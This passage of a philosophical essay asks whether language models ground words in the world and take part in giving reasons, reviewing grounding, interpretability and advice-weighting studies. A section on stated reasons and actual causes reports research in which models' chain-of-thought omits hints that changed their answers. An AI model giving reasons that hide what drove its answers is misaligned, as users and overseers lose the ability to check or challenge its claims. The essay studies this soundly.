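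Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted these predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which makes no physical sense. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a program that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

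The model's failure to find Newton's law doesn't show that it has no map, or that its states have nothing to do with planets. Kepler was certainly thinking about planets, and he predicted their orbits very well before anyone knew the law of gravitation. A rat can also find its way round a room without knowing any mechanics. Another result from the same experiments is more damaging. A map is of little use for finding one's way if it shows nearby towns as far apart, and in new tasks based on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, the model often gave different answers for very similar arrangements and similar answers for very different ones.

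The walker's line comes nearest of these worlds to testing Sellars's condition, because the model has to track somebody's location. All the models did well with two positions and worse as the number grew, and the transformer consistently did worse than the others. Even a perfect score would not have met the condition, since the model isn't the walker and doesn't choose the steps. A proper test would need a system that moves around and uses a record of where it is. An experimenter could alter that record, as researchers altered the Othello model's record of the discs, and see whether the system sets off in the wrong direction.

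### From a scene to a word inside a model

Researchers can also use interventions to find out how a scene comes to prompt a word. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children. The transcripts included what people said and also what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for when it appeared in a description of the scene and another for when someone said it. At first, the scene token for "book" was no more closely related to the spoken token for "book" than to the one for "spoon", so the model couldn't succeed by copying.

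The test used 100 common nouns. The model read a scene in which a child asked for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this", and the researchers measured how strongly it expected "book" next. They then replaced the book in the scene with each of the other 99 things in turn. For each word they calculated the average of

log [*P*(spoken word | matching scene) / *P*(spoken word | other scene)],

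which is greater than zero if the matching scene makes the word more likely. For transformers, and for a newer design called Mamba-2, this number rose steadily during training. For LSTMs it hardly rose at all. The models might just have learned which tokens often occur near each other, and early in training such counts did predict which words benefited most. Later the counts predicted less and less while the benefit kept growing. This rules out the simplest statistical explanation, though not more complicated ones, since the researchers counted only how often the two tokens for a word occurred in the same stretch of text.

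Wu and colleagues then looked for the mechanism. A transformer contains many components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting the next one. In a 12-layer transformer, a few heads in the middle layers carried information from the book in the scene to the position just before the spoken "book". This was an observation about the model's states, so it is open to the same doubt as decoding.

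The researchers tested this by switching those heads off and measuring surprisal, −log *P*, which is higher when the model gives the correct word a lower probability. Late in training, switching them off raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers, left it at 4.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct word less than half its former probability. Switching off another group of heads, in earlier layers, that seemed to collect information about the scene did no more harm than switching off random ones.

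These experiments show that the models use the connection between scene and word, but the scene is a written description, typed by a transcriber who saw the book. The experiments therefore trace a connection from one symbol to another. Wu and colleagues accept that this part of their work can be seen as a study of how models bind symbols together. In Quine's terms, the experiments resemble testing stimulus meaning on a text-only model, where a written report of a rabbit prompts the model to answer yes.

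They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. The image part had learned from pictures alone, so no words could have entered the model through it. For the mismatched scenes, another program painted over the object. The photograph still made the right word more likely, though the effect was a little smaller. Switching off the heads that carried information from the object's part of the picture raised the surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it only to 8.11.

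In this version, a camera had photographed a real object, and the experiment shows which components carry the object's effect to the word. In Quine's terms, this fills in part of the mechanism behind an observation sentence, a mechanism he left to neurophysiology in humans. In Sellars's terms, it traces a language-entry move through the machine. A similar study of a parrot's brain might find the nerve cells that connect red things with its squawk of "red", but Sellars would still want to know what else the parrot could do with the word.

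Wu and colleagues found heads that behave the same way in LLaVA, a much larger model that answers questions about pictures, but they did not systematically switch them off. Doing so takes a lot of computation because there are so many image tokens, and information about an object can end up in tokens from other parts of the picture. For models of that size, the evidence that these heads connect objects with words is still observational.

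## Whether language models give and respond to reasons

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a shed and answers, "There's a dog by the shed." By switching off attention heads, researchers may be able to trace how the animal in the picture led to the word "dog". Sellars and Brandom would not yet agree that the model has claimed anything, because for them a claim is something a speaker can use as a reason and may have to give reasons for. An experimenter can test a speaker for this in several ways:

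- *Inference.* She accepts what follows from her claim and rejects what doesn't. A dog by the shed is an animal by the shed, but it may or may not be barking.
- *Withdrawal.* She gives up the claim when she loses her ground for it. If she was relying on a neighbour who turns out to have meant another shed, she takes it back.
- *Steadiness.* She keeps to the claim when someone only presses her. "Are you really sure?" is not evidence about dogs.
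- *Candour.* The reasons she gives are the ones that led her to make the claim.

Philosophers disagree about whether a model that did all this would be giving reasons or only producing text that resembles them.

### Brandom's question about machines

In his discussion of artificial intelligence in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom asked whether an algorithm could build the ability to use a language out of abilities that a creature without language might have. Long multiplication can be built this way out of multiplying single digits, carrying and adding, but Brandom doubted that the ability to use a language can.

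Brandom's doubt concerned how a speaker revises her beliefs when she learns something new. When the girl's brother sees the fox, he has to give up his belief that there is a dog by the shed, and perhaps his plan to fetch it a bone, but not his belief that Vienna is on the Danube. Almost any belief might bear on any other, given suitable further beliefs, so no list made in advance can settle which ones to check. Fodor had illustrated the difficulty by calling every particle in the universe a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. Switching the refrigerator off changes a fact about every particle, and a sensible person ignores these changes. Brandom argued that only a language user can consider such properties at all, so the ability to ignore them can't be one of the simpler abilities from which an algorithm builds the ability to talk. He thought training might succeed where an algorithm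 fails.

A language model complicates this contrast. Its developers produced its abilities by training, without breaking talking down into steps, yet the trained model is itself an algorithm made up of simple arithmetic. If it uses a language in the full sense, Brandom's doubt was mistaken. Someone who shares the doubt should expect models to make mistakes about what to revise and what to leave alone, and experiments can test whether they do.

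### Norms that people leave in their texts

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's account of meaning suits language models well. The account centres on material inferences, which depend on the content of the words rather than on logical form. "I have twenty dollars, so I can buy this twenty-dollar paperback" is a reasonable inference, although it fails if the shop is shut. To make it formally valid, a logician would have to add premises about the shop, the stock and the journey there. Language models learn such inferences from texts in which people make them, without anyone programming them in.

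Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that theories like Brandom's count too much as part of a phrase's meaning. If people infer that brown cows are dangerous, danger would become part of what "brown cow" means, although it is a fact about cattle and not part of the meaning of "brown" or "cow". Arai and Tsugawa reply with Quine's argument, from "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), that no sharp line separates truths of meaning from truths of fact. A model learns from "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" by the same mechanism, without labels for the two kinds of truth. But a model could still learn a difference between them by that mechanism, because writers take back the claim about cows after meeting a few gentle ones but don't check whether bachelors are unmarried.

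Brandom's account of meaning fits language models imperfectly, and those who apply it to them acknowledge some of the limits. Brandom counts the circumstances in which someone may observe a thing as part of a word's meaning. A text-only model fits only a view that leaves perception out, which he calls hyper-inferentialism and rejects. He also takes whole claims as basic, whereas a model computes with continuous vectors.

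Their boldest proposal is that training on feedback supplies a standard of correctness. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict the judges' preferences by scoring answers, and its scores then guide the language model's training. If *r*₁ is its score for the answer the judges preferred and *r*₂ its score for the other, the reward model's training lowers the average of

−ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

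The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score equally, and it falls to about 0.05 when the preferred answer scores 3 higher. Arai and Tsugawa regard a low rating as a sanction in Brandom's sense, and they propose that truth, for such a model, is what it and the people it deals with come to agree on.

Brandom wouldn't accept that account of truth, since he thinks a whole community can be wrong. The ratings also differ from the sanctions he describes, because a judge who compares two answers to one prompt doesn't hold the model to anything it told someone else. The model could score well even if it recommended a treatment to one patient and warned a similar patient against it in another conversation, an inconsistency that a doctor would have to explain.

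Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, dismisses the symbol grounding problem by appealing to norms. "This is a dog" has a meaning and "tkr br drkg" has none because a community has norms for using the first and not the second. People who follow those norms leave patterns in what they write, and a model can learn the norms from the patterns. Gubelmann extends the octopus story with two more islanders, experts at fighting off bears with sticks, who talk about nothing else. After listening to them for long enough, an octopus could advise a castaway facing a bear, though it had never come across a bear or a stick. In his view, words don't need any further connection to things. He leaves open whether the models understand.

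An account based on these norms still has to mention dogs, however, because one norm for "dog" is that people should apply the word to dogs. A text-only model can't comply with that norm, because it has no entry moves. Gubelmann also denies that a model's internal states need grounding. He thinks only symbols in something like Fodor's language of thought need it, and he sees no reason to suppose that a model contains any. But a frog presumably has no language of thought either, and Millikan and Neander could still ask what the signal from its eye represents.

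### Following a norm and conforming to one

In *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, Sambrotta (2026) defends that article's argument that current models remain outside the practices in which people undertake commitments and assess one another's. Both papers rely on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely acting in accordance with it. On this view, models merely conform to patterns of good inference. Their training, including training on feedback, gives them statistical regularities among words but no grasp of norms, whereas a child learns from people who treat her as answerable for what she says.

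This argument needs more support than the word "statistical" provides. A neuroscientist could describe how applause changed the connections in the child's brain without mentioning a norm, and the child might still be following one. Sellars held that such descriptions never settle whether someone is entitled to a claim. If he is right, a statistical description of a model can't establish that it lacks entitlement. A model trained by judges also seems to show what he called pattern-governed behaviour, which is more than accidental conformity.

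Sambrotta's point about answerability is harder to meet. Parents treat a child as answerable before she can answer for what she says, but she later defends what she has said and begins to hold them to what they say. He concludes that a model only simulates assertion. He says it doesn't assert on someone else's behalf, as a spokeswoman does, because usually nobody has authorised the content. He also doesn't accept that it makes a beginner's assertions, since he thinks a beginner has some sensitivity to norms of inference and a model has none. He finds it more illuminating to say that users make believe that someone is asserting something, and he calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts". Make-believe fits some conversations better than others. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot how many tablets she may take, and then takes that many, isn't pretending to have received an answer.

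Floridi and colleagues, replying to Gubelmann, distinguish taking part in norms from being something people use within a practice governed by norms. They place models in the second category. Leighton (2026) holds in *Do LLMs Speak?* that models do take part in linguistic practice, though not as responsible speakers.

Leighton begins with the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between two kinds of representation. A fuel gauge represents its surroundings by varying with them, whereas a sentence represents through what follows from it and what it rules out. Leighton accepts that models represent by inference. He then asks how sentences also come to be about their surroundings, since they don't do it the way a gauge does. A map of Pittsburgh, for example, does not change when the city builds a street, so people have to revise it. He proposes that a map or a sentence is about the world when people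 are entitled to treat it that way, within a practice where anyone may challenge it and where observations and failed plans count against it. Whether a model's output is about the world depends on whether such a practice is enough, or whether the output also needs a speaker's intention, a causal link or a history of selection behind it.

The map is a difficult case for Leighton's proposal because it becomes wrong on the day the street opens, even if nobody notices for a year. Leighton can say that people's entitlement lapses that day, because he makes entitlement depend on how things are. But then something must make the map answerable to that street rather than to one in Cleveland, which raises the question about grounding again.

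Leighton also distinguishes norm-sensitivity from norm-responsibility. If a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, the model apologises and corrects itself, but it may give the wrong answer again in a new conversation. It adjusts to the norm that people should correct their mistakes, but in his view it doesn't take responsibility for the mistake.

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that the extreme complexity of a neural network doesn't prevent a system built on it from being a rational agent. On this view, any system that can offer reasons and ask others for theirs has a place in the space of reasons. This seems right about complexity, since people exchanged reasons for thousands of years without knowing how their brains worked. The dispute with Sambrotta is over what counts as exchanging reasons, and it helps to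 look at how models respond when someone gives them a reason or takes one away.

### Taking a claim back

Older results on inference were mixed. Gubelmann cites work from 2023 concluding that language models were not very good at recognising valid deductions, and Arai and Tsugawa mention continuing trouble with judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models have changed too much since then for those results to be much evidence about current ones. The results also concern formal validity more than the inference about the paperback, where a speaker has to know that a closed shop matters and the colour of the cover does not.

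Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, treated a system's opening statement as a set of commitments and tried to make the system withdraw one. He first forced it to use morally loaded terms, then stipulated an empirical finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The system stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but he found that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". This is weak evidence because it is one reader's interpretation of one system.

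A stronger test would use pairs of challenges. Suppose a model has concluded from a timetable that the train leaves at three. In one conversation the experimenter adds that the timetable is last year's, and in another that it was a gift from a cousin. A model that responds to reasons has to treat the two remarks differently. If it gives up its conclusion in both conversations, it is only deferring to the experimenter, and if it keeps its conclusion in both, it is ignoring her.

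### An answer under pressure

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how much advice influences a model. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers then gave it an answer from an invented second model and told it how often that model was right. The second answer matched the first, contradicted it, or was masked. The researchers also either left the first answer in the text or replaced it with "xx".

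The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The model changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the researchers hid its first answer, and 13.1 per cent when they left it visible. With opposing advice, the rates were 85.0 and 39.2 per cent. The model never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice was masked. Seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to the two options, although this added no new information about the city.

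In another task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its displayed answer with the wrong one. The model changed the substituted answers 74.5 per cent of the time and its own answers 8.8 per cent of the time, so it wasn't simply copying.

To judge whether the model gave advice too much weight, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes's theorem. Let *p* be her confidence in her first answer and *q* the adviser's accuracy. After opposing advice, her confidence in that answer should be

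*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

This is more than one half exactly when *p* is greater than *q*. So she should keep her answer if she is more confident of it than the adviser is accurate. With the first answer hidden, Gemma needed far more confidence than that:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which an ideal reasoner keeps her answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept its answer |
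|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The prompt told the model that the adviser was right half the time on a question with two options, which is no better than a coin toss. Such advice gave the model no reason to change its answer, yet it was usually enough to overturn one in which the model's confidence was 0.7. Some of these changes were random, because the model also occasionally changed hidden answers without any advice. Overall, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice only 1.10 times as far.

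GPT-4o also overweighted opposing advice, and both GPT-4o and o1-preview tended to keep an answer that was displayed. All these models are old by now, and newer ones may do better, but the results still show that responding to reasons comes in degrees. Gemma changed its answer more often when the adviser was better and less often when it was confident, so reasons affected it in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Its tendency to keep a displayed answer is odder. Someone who worked out a sum yesterday and has forgotten the steps can reasonably trust the total in her notebook, but Gemma had the same information both times, so seeing its first answer gave it almost no further reason to keep it.

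### Stated reasons and actual causes

Many recent models produce reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning includes what led to the answer, researchers ask a question twice, once with an added cue, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model answers B only with the cue, the cue probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

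Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this with multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, described the influence of the cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training. A further experiment suggested that training with reward models makes such descriptions less faithful, which might partly explain the difference. If so, training on the ratings that Arai and Tsugawa regard as a source of norms can also lead a model to give reasons that sound better than the real ones. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used similar cues in 2025 and also found that reasoning models often did not mention them.

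*Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often newer models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer, as judged by a version of Claude Sonnet. Averaged over five types of hint, the rate ranged from 39.8 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. Models acknowledged hints about grading 73.8 per cent of the time, but hints that worked through pressure to be consistent only 34.2 per cent. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, acknowledged 96.4 per cent of the grading hints and 24.2 per cent of those that invited it to agree with someone. A model's candour therefore varies too much with the type of hint to be measured once and relied on.

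The low figure for consistency bears on Kumaran and colleagues' results. If newer models also favour their earlier answer because it is visible in the context, their reasoning may seldom mention this. A user who asked for a model's reasons would then get considerations about the question, and would have no way to object that the model was relying on its own earlier answer.

### Accurate reasons and answerable speakers

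People do badly on similar tests. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an onlooker would.

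Sellars's space of reasons concerns justification, and a justification can be sound even if something else produced the belief. He didn't require an accurate account of what caused one's answer, so these shoppers' mistake about why they chose the stockings doesn't put them outside that space. Suppose a juror votes to convict partly because the prosecutor spoke last, but defends her vote by pointing to fingerprints on the safe. She may still be right about the fingerprints even though she is wrong about what caused her vote, and the other jurors can examine what she says.

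Answerability still requires some connection between the stated reason and the claim. If the fingerprints turn out to belong to the owner of the safe, the juror has to change her vote or find other grounds. If she does neither, the fingerprints were never her reason in any sense that matters to the rest of the jury. Whether a reason correctly describes how the speaker reached her claim therefore matters less than whether she lets it govern what she says next. An experimenter can test this in a model by challenging the reasons it has given, as in the timetable example, without first finding out what caused its answer.

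Hidden cues remain a defect by this standard. If a model answers B because of a remark about a professor, but its reasoning mentions only chemistry, the user will check the chemistry and never ask whether the professor is reliable. Relying on the professor might have been reasonable, but the user can't challenge it. The shoppers' explanations had the same defect, although nobody was going to act on their opinion of the stockings.

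The issue arises more clearly when models report their own states. Kumaran and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' stated confidence matched fairly well how often they were right. But a model could become reliable in this way by learning which kinds of question are hard, as an onlooker might. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could report their internal states without relying on this kind of inference. He added a vector associated with a particular concept to a Claude model's internal states and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. The best models named the concept in about a fifth of the trials, and they hardly ever reported one when he had added nothing. An onlooker who read only the conversation couldn't have identified the concept.

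Sellars's account allows for such a result, since he counted responses to one's own states among language-entry moves. But if these reports had to meet his standard for reports of colour, the speaker would also have to know that her reports are reliable. A model that was right a fifth of the time could not meet that standard, because its reports were not reliable.

### Who or what bears the commitment

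Once the brother knows about the fox, he can go back to his sister, because she will still be there and will probably remember what she said. If the remark came from a language model, it is less obvious whom he should go back to.

Leighton treats the model's repeating its mistake about Canberra in a new conversation as a sign that it never truly revised anything. That doesn't quite follow, because lasting memory seems necessary for lasting commitments but not for every commitment. A man with severe amnesia who takes back a remark did take it back, even if he has forgotten the whole conversation an hour later. His friends can hold him to what he says while they are talking, but they can't rely on his promise to ring next week.

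A model's record of what it has said is also unusually easy to tamper with. Kumaran and colleagues could erase the model's answer or replace it with a wrong one, and the model had only the text to rely on. When it changed the wrong answer about even numbers, it was correcting a claim it had never made. Someone could forge an entry in the girl's diary too, but she might remember that she never wrote it.

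A language model's commitments might belong to the trained model itself, meaning its fixed parameters. But the same parameters are used in many conversations at once, and the model may recommend a treatment to one patient while warning another against it. People also contradict themselves, and a friend can confront them with both remarks. If a user shows the model both transcripts, it can reconcile them in that conversation, but the two patients will still believe what it told them.

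A single conversation is a better candidate for an exchange of reasons while it lasts, because the user can ask for reasons and the model can answer or concede. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games*, a short workshop paper that starts from Sellars's entry and exit moves, looks for meaning in the dialogue between users and a system rather than in the model's inner layers. It describes constructing meaning as a responsibility that the user and the system share. After the conversation ends, however, only the user can still bear that responsibility.

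Developers can give a system memory that lasts between conversations. Leighton replies that retrieving an earlier statement is not the same as owning it, because the system can repeat or reject the statement as the context suggests, without any pressure to resolve the conflict. That describes a poor use of memory. An assistant that had told a customer her boiler was safe might find a recall notice a month later, search its records for everyone it had told the same thing, and warn them before anyone asked. This would be better evidence of ownership than any apology. Leighton would still deny ownership if the assistant had no awareness of itself as bound by what it said. He limits his argument to current designs, but he also says that better training will not close the gap, because the difference between a tool and an agent is conceptual. That may well be true, but deciding whether a particular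 system is a tool or an agent still takes evidence about that system.

Being wrong must also have consequences for whoever is answerable. In Brandom's account, a speaker who makes a mistake loses entitlement, and other people stop taking her word. This can happen to a model, since a hospital that catches it giving wrong doses may stop consulting it. But the girl has a stake in whether her brother believes her, and it is doubtful that a model has a stake in anything. Retraining a model after its mistakes affects its later behaviour much as correcting a child does, but retraining alone does nothing for the people who relied on the earlier answers.

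Leighton therefore assigns responsibility to the people who develop, deploy and use these systems, and the law has begun to do the same. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot spoke on the airline's behalf, whereas in most conversations with such systems, according to Sambrotta, there is no one on whose behalf they speak. The airline could pay for the mistake, but it had never decided to give the passenger that information, which contradicted its published policy. By contrast, when the brother challenges his sister about the dog, she has to answer for a judgment she made herself after looking at the animal.
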